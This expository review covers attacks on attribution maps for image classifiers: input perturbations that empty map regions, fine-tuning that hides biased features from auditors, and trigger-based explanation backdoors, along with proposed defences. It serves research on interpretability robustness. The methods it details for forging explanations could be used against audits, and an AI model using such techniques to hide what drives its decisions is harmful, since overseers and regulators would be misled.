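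*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* also proposed using several explanation methods together as a defence, two years before the blank-square test. It named two difficulties: the methods may disagree so much that they are hard to combine well, and an attacker could adapt by optimising against all of them at once. Rieger and Hansen tested the second difficulty directly by attacking the aggregate.

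### The target-map attack on the aggregate

Most of Rieger and Hansen's evidence for the aggregate comes from a companion test, in which the attacker tried to make the map resemble another image's map. As in the blank-square test, the attacker knew how the aggregate was composed and attacked it directly. The similarity figures in the table show how much the attack increased the similarity between the two maps, so a lower figure means a more resistant map.

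| Attacked map | Gain in Pearson correlation | Gain in top-10% overlap | Mean squared change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Aggregate | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The aggregate did best on both measures of similarity, and the standard errors of about 0.01 are far too small to explain the gap. On a third measure, the mean squared error between map and target, it was almost level with saliency. The error fell by 0.89 billionths for the aggregate and 0.92 billionths for saliency. The aggregate weakened this attack but didn't stop it, since a gain of 0.54 in correlation is still a substantial success for the attacker.

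The last column shows that the attack on the aggregate changed the image least. Its mean squared change was half that of the attack on saliency and an eighth that of the attack on guided backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen take this as further evidence that averaging removes vulnerabilities, but the aggregate may have faced a weaker attack, because a search that changes the image less will usually also change the map less. The searches had no fixed limit on how much they could change the image, so the size of the change depended on the steps each search took.

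The size of the change can't be the only factor. The attack on LRP changed the image less than half as much as the attack on guided backpropagation, yet it moved the map closer to its target. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could limit the change equally for every method, as Ghorbani and colleagues did in their attacks, and run each search until it stopped improving.

### How reliable is the aggregate's lead?

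An attack that falls short doesn't prove that a map is robust, because a better search might succeed. The 14 per cent is therefore an upper limit on what the aggregate would retain against the best possible attack. Rieger and Hansen report one setting for the search against the aggregate and don't say that they tried others. An attacker could vary the size of the steps, run the search for longer, or give extra weight to whichever of the three maps was hardest to empty.

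The blank-square tables have no error bars, although the target-map table does. With 100 images, the standard error of an average is a tenth of the standard deviation between images. In July, the aggregate ended with a share of 0.051 and saliency with 0.021. If the two results were independent, that gap would be within two standard errors only if the shares had a standard deviation of at least about 0.11, twice the aggregate's average. The shares could vary that much if the attack failed badly on a few images, but the aggregate's lead is probably real.

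The March lead is less secure. The aggregate ended with a share of 0.031 and integrated gradients with 0.023, and a standard deviation of 0.028 would be enough to put the gap within two standard errors. A standard deviation of that size would not be unusual, since it is below the aggregate's average share. An image-by-image comparison would be more precise, but neither version provides the data for one.

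The erasure tables also leave out the attack's side effects: the fraction of images that kept their class, the change in the network's outputs and the change to the image. Rieger and Hansen looked at altered images and saw no difference from the originals. This is the only check they describe for the blank-square attack, so a reader can't tell whether emptying the aggregate's square had larger side effects than emptying the others.

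The square was an arbitrary choice, and the large difference between the two versions shows that the result depends on the region. The centre started with only about one and a half times the relevance it would have if relevance were spread evenly across the map. In some photographs the object may have been mostly outside the square, which would also make the square easier to empty. A real attacker would want to hide a particular object, and a region drawn around the strongest evidence could be harder to clear.

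All the attacks used one network, VGG16, from 2014. Rieger and Hansen's evidence for resistance to attack also comes from a different aggregate than their evidence for accuracy. In the preprint's accuracy tests, the aggregate combined five methods, including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. It identified the important parts of ImageNet photographs at least as well as any single method on all five networks. On VGG19, for example, it scored 86.6, just ahead of Grad-CAM with 86.1. The attacked aggregate combined only three methods and included neither Grad-CAM nor SmoothGrad.

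No one seems to have published a replication of the blank-square test or a later attack on an averaged explanation. Baniecki and Biecek's 2023 survey cites Rieger and Hansen's aggregate as a defence but lists no attack on an aggregate.

The closest later experiment is in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), which introduces an explanation method called SRD. The experiment also used VGG16, with 100 pairs of ImageNet images, a target-map attack and the same learning rate for every method. It compared SRD with saliency, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a version of LRP by measuring how much each altered map still resembled the original. SRD's maps resembled the originals most. In one example, a picture of a goldfish, the attack removed the evidence for the fish from the other methods' maps while the network's output scores stayed the same. The experiment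 did not include an aggregate.

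## Can the network be altered so that a region never shows?

An attacker who controls the network can retrain it so that a region of the attribution map stays dark on most images, including images the attacker has never seen. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) did this to three ImageNet classifiers in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, and accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points.

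### Fine-tuning against the map

Heo and colleagues start from a trained network and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training for a short time with a changed goal. The new loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_F.$$

$\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the predictions accurate. $\mathcal{L}_F$ is a penalty on the map, and $\lambda$ scales it. The attacker lowers the sum by adjusting the network's weights $w$, without changing the images.

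The Location penalty compares each map with a mask $z$, which is 0 where the attacker wants no relevance and 1 where the attacker wants a lot:

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \frac{1}{d}\, \|h(x; w) - z\|^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $d$ is the number of cells in the map, and $h(x;w)$ is the map of image $x$. On ImageNet, the mask was 0 in a central rectangle spanning five sevenths of the width and height (about half the image's area) and 1 in the surrounding frame.

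The Top-k penalty instead adds up the relevance of the pixels that mattered most to the original network:

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \sum_{i \in B(x)} |h_i(x; w)|,$$

where $B(x)$ is the top $k$ per cent of pixels in the original network's map of $x$. This set differs from image to image, so the penalty hides the main evidence wherever it lies. Replacing $B(x)$ with a fixed region $A$ would give plain region erasure, with no demand about where the relevance should go.

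On a ReLU network, fine-tuning is less likely to stall than the search for an altered image, because the explanation map depends directly on the weights. When a single unit $v\,\text{ReLU}(wx)$ is on, its gradient with respect to $x$ is $vw$, so the attacker can shrink the gradient by reducing $v$ or $w$ without switching the unit off.

Heo and colleagues illustrate the motive for the attack with a developer who has to submit an income-prediction system to a regulator. They trained a network with eight convolutional layers on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, and its LRP scores were high for race and sex. They then fine-tuned it with a mask that was 0 for those two features. The new explanation hid the bias, and the accuracy was essentially the same. They point out that the regulator would usually have neither the original network nor the training data to compare it with.

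A table of records suits this attack well because race is always in the same column. An object's position varies between photographs, so an attacker who wanted to hide a head covering in every applicant's photograph would need either a separate mask for each training image or something like the Top-k penalty to locate the covering.

### Results on ImageNet

Heo and colleagues fine-tuned each of three networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) against either Grad-CAM or LRP, then computed maps for 10,000 random validation images. They computed the LRP and gradient maps at a late layer instead of at the pixels, partly because LRP was easier to manipulate there.

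The Fooling Success Rate is the percentage of images that meet a threshold, which for the Location penalty is a mean squared difference of at most 0.2 between the map and the mask. The table gives these rates for the Location penalty and the loss of accuracy on all 50,000 validation images. Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network's first choice is right, while top-5 accuracy counts it as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

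| Map attacked | Network | Grad-CAM fooled | LRP fooled | Gradient fooled | Top-1 points lost | Top-5 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG19 | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet50 | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Grad-CAM | DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| LRP | VGG19 | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| LRP | ResNet50 | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% | 3.1 | 1.6 |
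| LRP | DenseNet121 | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Grad-CAM was easier to attack than LRP, with rates of 81.8 to 97.3 per cent compared with 26.6 to 87.5 per cent. The Top-k penalty also gave higher rates for Grad-CAM (96.0 to 99.9 per cent) than for LRP (53.8 to 96.3 per cent).

The fooling rate can be high even when the centres of the maps aren't empty. Suppose a map has 7 by 7 cells, with 25 in the centre and 24 in a frame at full brightness, 1. If every centre cell is at 0.6, the error is $25 \times 0.36 / 49$, or 0.18, and the map counts as fooled, although the centre still has a region share of 38 per cent. A map with an empty centre can also fail to count as fooled if only half of the frame lights up, because the error is then $12/49$, or 0.24. Heo and colleagues chose the thresholds by comparing the loss with how the maps looked during training. In *Disguising Attacks with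 Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) rejected such thresholds as subjective and reported the distances instead. Nobody has published the retained relevance for these networks, so it's hard to compare them with Rieger and Hansen's blank squares.

The attacks affected other explanation methods unevenly. Fine-tuning against LRP usually affected the gradient map too, while fine-tuning against Grad-CAM barely affected LRP. Oddly, on DenseNet121 an attack on LRP fooled the gradient map far more often than it fooled LRP itself. The gradient map of DenseNet121 may simply meet the threshold more easily, but Heo and colleagues give no rates for the unaltered networks that would let us check.

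They also tried a more ambitious attack on composite pictures of an elephant and a fire engine, which aimed to make the map for "elephant" highlight the fire engine and vice versa. When the attack targeted LRP, about 95 per cent of the LRP maps on VGG19 met the threshold for a swap, but none did on DenseNet121.

SmoothGrad was much harder to fool. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned VGG19 with the Location mask to attack gradient saliency, then inspected its SmoothGrad maps. The network lost about 10 points of top-5 accuracy before the maps looked convincingly wrong. To alter a SmoothGrad map, the attack has to change the gradient at many points around each image, which makes it harder to preserve the classifications. However, this attack targeted the plain gradient, and one aimed at SmoothGrad itself might have reduced accuracy less.

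### Does the altered network still use the same pixels?

Fine-tuning changes the network, so it might change what the network relies on as well as the map. In that case the new map could be accurate. Heo and colleagues checked this by removing pixels. They ranked an image's pixels by relevance, removed them from the top down, and recorded how far the network's output for the class fell. The summary measure, AOPC, is the average fall over the first $L$ removals:

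$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big( f_c(x^{(0)}) - f_c(x^{(k)}) \big),$$

where $f_c$ is the output for the class, $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals. If a map ranks the pixels well, the output falls quickly and AOPC is high.

The test used 10,000 images, the original DenseNet121 and a version fine-tuned to hide the top pixels of its Grad-CAM map. For each network, pixels were removed in the original map's order, the altered map's order and a random order. The two networks had almost identical curves when pixels were removed in the original map's order. Both networks' curves were lower with the altered map's order than with random removal.

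The first result suggests the altered network still depends on much the same pixels as the original. The second means the altered map is a worse guide to either network than chance. This makes sense because the attack pushed the most important pixels down the ranking.

This is good evidence for one network, one penalty and one explanation method. Heo and colleagues didn't run the test on the networks with an emptied centre or on the income network, where knowing whether race still affected the predictions would matter most. The curves are also averages, so they could hide changes on individual images. Removing pixels produces unnatural pictures, and two networks can behave differently on these even if they agree on every real photograph.

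### The directions that training leaves free

That last possibility also makes the attack work. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that real data fill only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. A random grid of pixel values, for example, almost never looks like a photograph. Training and testing fix the network's output on the manifold, and therefore its slope in directions that stay on it, but not its slope in the many more directions that leave it.

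Suppose that two pixels have the same value in every real image. The networks $g(x) = x_1$ and $\tilde g(x) = x_2$ then give the same output on all real data, as does every mixture

$$g_\lambda(x) = x_1 + \lambda (x_2 - x_1).$$

The gradient of this mixture is $(1-\lambda, \lambda)$. The attacker can choose any $\lambda$ without changing the test results, and $\lambda = 1$ removes all relevance from pixel 1.

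Anders and colleagues give a similar example, in which a bank's model decides on loans using gender, coded as 1 or −1, and income. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so gender has 90 per cent of the gradient's relevance. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is therefore zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times it to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and gender's share of the relevance falls to 0.06 per cent.

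The raw score for gender is still 0.9, because the attack only raised the other two scores. In the two-pixel example, the raw score does fall to zero, because pixel 2 is a perfect substitute for pixel 1, whereas neither income nor taxes can substitute for gender.

The general theorem covers curved manifolds. Let $S$ be a data manifold with $d$ dimensions in an input space with $D$ dimensions, let $g$ be a smooth classifier with bounded slopes, and let $h^t$ be any target map. Then another classifier $\tilde g$ exists such that, for every $x$ in $S$,

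$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big( h_{\tilde g, i}(x) - h^t_i(x) \big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}.$$

The maps here have a scale on which no entry is larger than 0.5 in absolute value. The proof has three steps:

1. Near each data point, choose coordinates so that $d$ of them run along the manifold and the other $D-d$ point away from it.
2. Add to $g$ a term equal to the target slope times the distance from the manifold. This term is zero on the data, so the output stays the same, but the slopes away from the manifold now equal the target.
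3. Blend these local functions into one smooth function over the whole space.

Only the $d$ slopes along the manifold can still differ from the target. Each contributes at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, which gives the limit of $d/D$. Anders and colleagues prove the theorem for gradient saliency, gradient times input and the plain LRP rule.

To hide a region, the attacker picks a target that is zero there. But the limit applies to the average over all pixels, so it doesn't guarantee that a small region will be empty. The limit can also be loose. For Fashion-MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, Anders and colleagues estimated the manifold with 30 dimensions. This gives a limit of 0.038, which allows a typical error of about 0.2 per pixel on a scale that reaches 0.5. The theorem also doesn't establish that fine-tuning a real network will find $\tilde g$.

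They therefore tested the attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, fine-tuning networks to keep their original outputs while showing the number 42 in every map. The structural similarity between the maps and the target was around 0.8. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 points on the first two datasets and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. The attack worked against gradient saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a single altered network. Integrated gradients averages over a line of inputs, but this did not prevent the attack, perhaps because most points between a black image and a photograph are also off the data manifold.

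Explanation methods that only query the network have the same weakness. LIME and SHAP estimate each feature's influence by feeding the model altered copies of an input, many of which don't resemble real data. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real data but behaves harmlessly on such copies, so the explanation looks fair. In *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) also showed that altering an unfair model can hide its decisive features from LIME.

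### Scores that rise together

An attacker can also change the gradients without relying on the manifold, by adding the same function $u(x)$ to every class score. This adds the gradient of $u$ to each score's gradient but changes no prediction on any input, because a classifier's decision and softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

For example, suppose class 1 has the score $x_1$ and class 2 has the score 0, so the decision depends only on pixel 1. Adding $u(x) = x_2 - x_1$ to both gives scores of $x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$. The difference is still $x_1$, but the gradient map for class 1 now puts all the relevance on pixel 2, which has no effect on the decision.

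Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, proposed to compute Grad-CAM from a difference of scores instead:

$$\Delta_c(x) = S_c(x) - \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{j \neq c} S_j(x),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Anything added equally to all scores cancels out. On ordinary networks, the new map was almost identical to Grad-CAM. They then fine-tuned four ImageNet networks for one epoch (one pass through the training data) with a mask that was 1 around the edges and 0 in the centre, and measured how far the maps of 5,000 images moved. For ResNet-50, the mean squared change was 0.232 for Grad-CAM and 0.057 for the new map. DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 also showed large improvements, but ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most recent design, did not: its figures were 0.111 and 0.115.

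Piland and colleagues fine-tuned each network once and computed every type of map on it. They didn't test an attacker who targets the score difference directly, and such an attacker could still use the directions that leave the manifold.

### Projecting the map onto the data

Anders and colleagues propose a remedy for those directions. They keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the manifold and discard the rest. If $q_1, \dots, q_d$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the manifold's tangent space at $x$, meaning the flat space that best fits it there, the projected map is

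$$\hat h(x) = P\,h(x), \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i q_i^{\top}.$$

Two networks that agree everywhere on the manifold have the same slopes along it, so their projected gradient maps are identical. In the example with two equal pixels, the only direction along the data raises both pixels together. Projection turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), so the attacker can no longer make the gradient at pixel 1 zero. In the loan example, the projected gradient gives gender 88 per cent of the relevance in both the original model and the altered one.

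Finding the manifold is the difficult part. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 has too few similar photographs for this, so they trained autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them, and took the directions from the reconstruction step. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expected ImageNet to be challenging and to require a lot of computation, and left it to future work.

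They also tested an attacker who knows about the projection and fine-tunes the network against the projected maps. After this attack, the projected maps resembled the target much less than ordinary maps did after an ordinary attack, even when the attacker gave the map more than twice as much weight in the loss. The protection is only partial when the manifold is estimated, because errors in the estimate leave some free directions in the map.

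Projection doesn't help against a function added to all class scores, since that function can vary along the manifold. An auditor would need to project the gradient of a score difference to close both gaps. The auditor would also need suitable data to estimate the manifold, which may be available only from the company under investigation.

### Maps that change on a signal

A network whose explanation maps highlighted the frame of every picture would soon look suspicious. Noppel and colleagues avoid this with an explanation-aware backdoor. The network gives normal predictions and maps until an image contains a small trigger pattern. The attacker fine-tunes the network on a mixture of ordinary and triggered images, with a different target map for each kind.

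They describe three versions. In the first, the trigger changes only the map. In the second, which they call a red herring, it changes the class and moves the relevance to a harmless part of the image. In the third, the full disguise, it changes only the class. Region erasure would be a case of the first, with a target map that is dark wherever the attacker wants to hide something.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a small ResNet with 91.9 per cent accuracy. In the red-herring attacks, accuracy on images without the trigger stayed between 91.0 and 92.1 per cent, and the trigger changed the predicted class in at least 99.4 per cent of cases. Gradient saliency was harder to control than Grad-CAM. When the trigger was meant to change only the map, the gradient maps of images without the trigger also changed, with an average squared difference of 0.60 from the original network's maps, compared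 with 0.10 for Grad-CAM.

Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack by Viering and colleagues in which the altered network normally shows a false Grad-CAM map, but a trigger brings back the original one. The network's owner could use the trigger to see the real explanations while everyone else sees the false ones.

### What could an auditor notice?

Unlike an input attack, model manipulation requires control of the weights. The owner has that control, as does a contractor who trains the network or an intruder who replaces the model file. Piland and colleagues needed about five hours on one graphics processor to fine-tune a network. The manipulation then applies to every image the network is given, so an auditor can't avoid it by using new photographs.

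Accuracy tests are a weak check. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK*, a systematic overview of attacks on explanations, distinguish a network that is about as accurate as the original from one that also makes the same mistakes, which is a much stricter condition. The largest drop in top-1 accuracy in Heo and colleagues' Location experiments was 3.1 points, on ResNet50, so at least 1,550 of the 50,000 validation images went from right to wrong. An auditor with the original network would notice this at once, but an auditor without it would see only an unremarkable accuracy of 73.0 per cent.

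Heo and colleagues also tried to expose the manipulation by adding random noise to the weights of a ResNet50 altered to keep the centre of the image out of its explanations. The test revealed little about the manipulation, because accuracy fell at about the same rate as the original network's and the attack's success rate didn't change radically.

Comparing maps from a second explanation method is a better check. After the Location attack on Grad-CAM, almost none of VGG19's LRP or gradient maps met the threshold for fooling, so an auditor who computed all three would have seen them disagree. This check isn't conclusive, though, because maps from unaltered networks also disagree, and Anders and colleagues fooled three methods with one network.

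An attack is much easier to detect when the original network is available for comparison. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, compared the layers of 36 backdoored networks with those of the originals. Some of the networks used batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales signals inside the network. In these networks, the attacks partly changed the scale and shift values that the batch normalisation layers learn, and left most of the other weights nearly unchanged.

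Kadir and colleagues' defence ignores the learned values when the network is in use and rescales the signals using only the current batch of images. It needs no retraining. On CIFAR-10, it cut the error in the Grad-CAM maps of triggered images from 0.33 to 0.05, while accuracy on those images fell from 89 to 85 per cent. It worked badly for gradient saliency. In one of these tests, on a dataset of traffic signs, accuracy on triggered images fell from 80 to 10 per cent. They tested only attacks with a trigger, so it isn't clear whether the defence would restore a region that the network hides on every image.

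Work on language models has reached a similar conclusion about comparing a model with its original. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for harmful bias that an attacker has planted during fine-tuning by comparing the model's outputs with those of its base version. This makes an audit possible, but harmless fine-tuning also changes the outputs, and those changes are hard to tell apart from the ones the attacker caused.

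The same problem affects attribution maps, because some developers fine-tune networks towards particular maps for good reasons. For example, they might penalize relevance in the background so that a classifier looks at the animal instead of the grass. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that this closely resembles model manipulation, so the developer may accidentally do no more than forge the explanation. Accuracy is a poor way to tell the difference, as an experiment by Piland and colleagues shows. They trained networks to detect fake irises, using maps drawn by human experts as the target for some and a meaningless frame for others. The networks trained with expert maps scored 0.972 for accuracy, and those trained with the frame scored 0.977.

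## Does an emptied region mean the explanation is wrong?

An emptied region is misleading if the network still relies on the pixels there, but it may be accurate if the attack has made the network rely on something else. The map alone can't show which has happened. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the attacks expose a fault in explanation methods or in the networks themselves.

### Fragile network or false explanation?

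One argument against the explanation is that its user may not be able to rely on it. Ghorbani and colleagues imagined a doctor who uses the map to choose where to take a biopsy. If two images look identical and get the same diagnosis, but their maps highlight different sections, the doctor has no good way to choose which map to follow.

In the same paper, Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the network, not the explanation method. Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the class score is to tiny changes at one image. The attack produces a new image, and the new map correctly gives the sensitivity there. The two maps differ because the network's sensitivity differs so much between two nearly identical images.

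Both views hold for the two-pixel network that outputs its larger pixel. At (1.00, 1.01), the map correctly shows that only pixel 2 affects the output, but a user who concluded that pixel 1 was useless would be wrong, since pixel 1 alone would still produce an output of 1.00. The gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so a correct map can still mislead users, most of whom want to know what evidence the network relied on.

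Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argued that the evidence a model uses may itself change when the input is altered. To test this without relying on any explanation method, they built a text classifier in two parts. One part selects about a fifth of the words in a text, and the other classifies the text as positive or negative from those words alone, so the selected words are certain to be the evidence. They then replaced words with near-synonyms, searching for versions that kept the same classification but changed the selection. With 10 per cent of the words replaced, 31.8 per cent of the texts had a version whose selected words shared none with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20 per cent replaced, the figure was 50.5 per cent.

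A network can therefore keep its answer while switching to different evidence, and a good map should then change. It's less clear how often this happens with photographs. A fifth of a short sentence is only a few words, and an attacker can displace all of them. Ju and colleagues point out that with two classes, random reasoning would give the same answer half the time. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so it is much less likely to keep its answer by chance.

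Some instability may also be unavoidable. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, in general, no single attribution method can always tell people how to change a decision and also give explanations that change only slightly when the input changes slightly.

For example, suppose a system approves any value below 0 or above 10, and a user can change their value by at most 6. At 2, the user can only get approved by moving down, so the attribution must point down. At 8, it must point up. An attribution that changes continuously must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though approval is within reach. The theorem doesn't justify every emptied region, because it doesn't imply that a typical photograph lies near such a point.

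An explanation map can be correct even if the object is dark in it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that people can mark where an object is, but not which evidence a network uses, and the two may differ. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, an accurate map would leave the cow dark even without an attack.

### A patch with a known effect

Subramanya and colleagues designed an experiment in which they knew the cause of the classification. They pasted their adversarial patch, which covers 8.2 per cent of the image, into the top-left corner and left every other pixel alone. Inside the patch, they could choose any pixel values. An ordinary patch of this kind makes the network choose a wrong class, such as "soccer ball" for a picture of a French bulldog, and Grad-CAM highlights the patch strongly. They then looked for patches that would change the class without showing up in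 the map, by minimising

$$\ell(x', t) + \lambda \sum_{i \in A} m_i(x').$$

Here $x'$ is the image with the patch, $t$ is the target class, and $\ell$ is a loss that is small when the network predicts $t$. The sum is the patch's region share in the Grad-CAM map for $t$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the targeted version, $t$ was chosen at random from the 999 wrong classes. In the non-targeted version, any wrong class was acceptable, and the map was for whichever class the network predicted. The table gives the results for VGG19 on 50,000 ImageNet images.

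| Patch | Images that kept their class | Images that reached the target class | Patch's share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, non-targeted | 0.06% | – | 50.87% |
| Hidden, non-targeted | 0.05% | – | 2.61% |
| Ordinary, targeted | 0.02% | 99.98% | 76.26% |
| Hidden, targeted | 2.95% | 77.88% | 6.80% |

Both hidden patches received less relevance than the 8.2 per cent they would have had in a flat map.

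Changing only a patch answers an objection to the usual input attacks, which can change every pixel. The altered image may contain stronger evidence for the same class outside the emptied region, and a map that highlights that evidence would then be correct. Subramanya and colleagues raise this objection against Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments and concede that it applies to their own attacks on whole images. With a patch, the rest of the image is unchanged, and the network classified the image as a French bulldog without the patch. Only the patch can account for the change to "soccer ball", so an accurate map for "soccer ball" should highlight the patch.

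The argument has a gap, because a patch can also change the predicted class by lowering the original class's score. If the patch only lowered the score for "French bulldog", the network might predict a similar breed. The evidence for that breed would be the dog, and Grad-CAM would be right to highlight it. This could explain part of the non-targeted result, but it is a much less plausible explanation of the targeted result, because a bulldog provides little evidence for a soccer ball or most other randomly chosen classes.

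In the targeted result, about 22 per cent of the hidden patches missed their target. If the average share of 6.80 per cent includes those failures, the successful patches could have had a higher average. But even if every failed patch had a share of zero, the successful ones would average only 8.7 per cent, about the same as in a flat map.

The results were similar on two other networks, with the patch in the top-right corner. The patch's share fell from 61.9 to 8.2 per cent on ResNet-34 and from 71.3 to 5.3 per cent on DenseNet-121, and the hidden patches reached their target in more than 90 per cent of images. Subramanya and colleagues also attacked GAIN, a network trained with outlines of objects to improve its Grad-CAM maps. The patch's share fell from 37.9 to 3.2 per cent, and the attack succeeded at least as often as before.

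They also made one patch per class for GAIN, each meant to work on many images. Two of the ordinary patches, which were not optimised to be hidden, barely showed up in Grad-CAM. The "bus" patch had a share of 0.0 per cent and the "potted plant" patch 1.1 per cent, although they changed the class as intended in 92.6 and 98.7 per cent of images. Grad-CAM can therefore miss a known cause even when the patch wasn't designed to avoid detection.

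The experiment is strong evidence that a Grad-CAM map can be false. But it isn't region erasure in the full sense, because the patch is visible and the class changes. It therefore doesn't show that the map is false when an imperceptible change empties a region and the class stays the same.

### What can be said for Grad-CAM?

Grad-CAM's low resolution does little to explain the emptied region. On VGG, a patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers 16 of the map's 196 cells, so the map is fine enough to show it.

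A better defence is that information spreads sideways as it passes through the network. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a version of VGG16 whose final layers could use only the top five of the 14 rows of cells. Those cells sit over the top 80 rows of pixels, but the network could still use the top 170, so pixels can influence cells up to 90 pixels away. Evidence from a patch might therefore end up in neighbouring cells. Grad-CAM would then correctly show where the evidence lies in the last convolutional layer, but not where it came from in the image.

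Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured this spread in ResNet-50 and in ViT-B/16, a transformer for images. They compared pictures with and without a visual cue, such as a water background behind a bird. At each layer, they replaced the network's internal values at the cue's location with those from the picture without the cue. In early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect on the class score, but from a median of 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network, it no longer did. Grad-CAM computes its map from a layer beyond that point. However, backgrounds are much larger than Subramanya and colleagues' patches, so a patch's influence may spread at a different depth.

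This defence justifies the calculation but not the usual way of displaying it, which is to lay the map over the photograph. People take a bright area to mean that the pixels underneath it matter.

Grad-CAM also has a fault that spreading doesn't explain. It averages the gradient over each grid of features, so positive and negative gradients can cancel. Suppose a grid has two cells, one with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1, and the other with an activation of 0 and a gradient of −1. The average gradient is zero, so the grid adds nothing to the map, even though its active cell supports the class. An attacker could exploit this cancellation to hide a patch, though Subramanya and colleagues don't establish that their patches work this way.

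The same fault can make Grad-CAM highlight pixels that have no effect. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the image, could not influence the output. The network still had a top-5 accuracy of 87.0 per cent, compared with 90.4 per cent for a version without the restriction. They made 200 test pictures with one animal above another of the same kind, so that the lower one lay in the unusable area. Grad-CAM gave that area about 22 per cent of the map, measured by the square root of the summed squares. A flat map would give it 49 per cent, so Grad-CAM reduced the area's relevance, but not to zero.

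HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, multiplies activations and gradients cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first. It gave no relevance to the area the network couldn't use, but it also gave none to another 37 per cent of the image, which the network could use. So even without an attack, an empty region in a HiResCAM map is weak evidence that the network ignored that region.

### Removing the emptied region

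When an attack preserves the class, there is no patch to serve as a known cause. An experimenter can instead remove the emptied region $A$ from the altered image $x'$ and measure how far the class score falls:

$$\Delta_A(x') = S_c(x') - S_c(x'_{A \to b}),$$

where $x'_{A \to b}$ is the altered image with region $A$ replaced by some filling $b$, such as black or a blur. Heo and colleagues' pixel-removal check on their altered networks follows the same idea. For an input attack, it helps to remove the same region from the original image as well:

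| Fall in score, original image | Fall in score, altered image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The network still uses the region, so the empty map is misleading |
| Large | Small | The network now relies on other evidence, so the map may be right to change |
| Small | Small | The region never mattered much, or other evidence can replace it |

Rieger and Hansen didn't report this test for their blank squares. Guessing the result from the small size of the change alone would be risky, because the attack preserves the score of the intact image but doesn't constrain the score of the image with a hole in it.

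Subramanya and colleagues ran something close to a removal test on GAIN. They computed occlusion maps, which show how far the score falls as a small black box slides across the image. An ordinary patch had 80.44 per cent of the relevance in these maps, and a patch designed to hide from Grad-CAM had 31.59 per cent. They count this as successful hiding, but it is almost four times the share the patch would have if relevance were spread evenly across the image. The network still depended heavily on the patch, and a user who looked at the occlusion map would probably have noticed it.

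### How removal can mislead

A photograph with a black square in the middle is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the network has lost evidence or because the image is strange. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters what replaces the removed pixels. They ranked more than 15 explanation methods by deletion, which removes pixels in order of relevance and records how fast the score falls. With the same ResNet-50 and more than 2,000 images, the ranking changed considerably from one filling to another.

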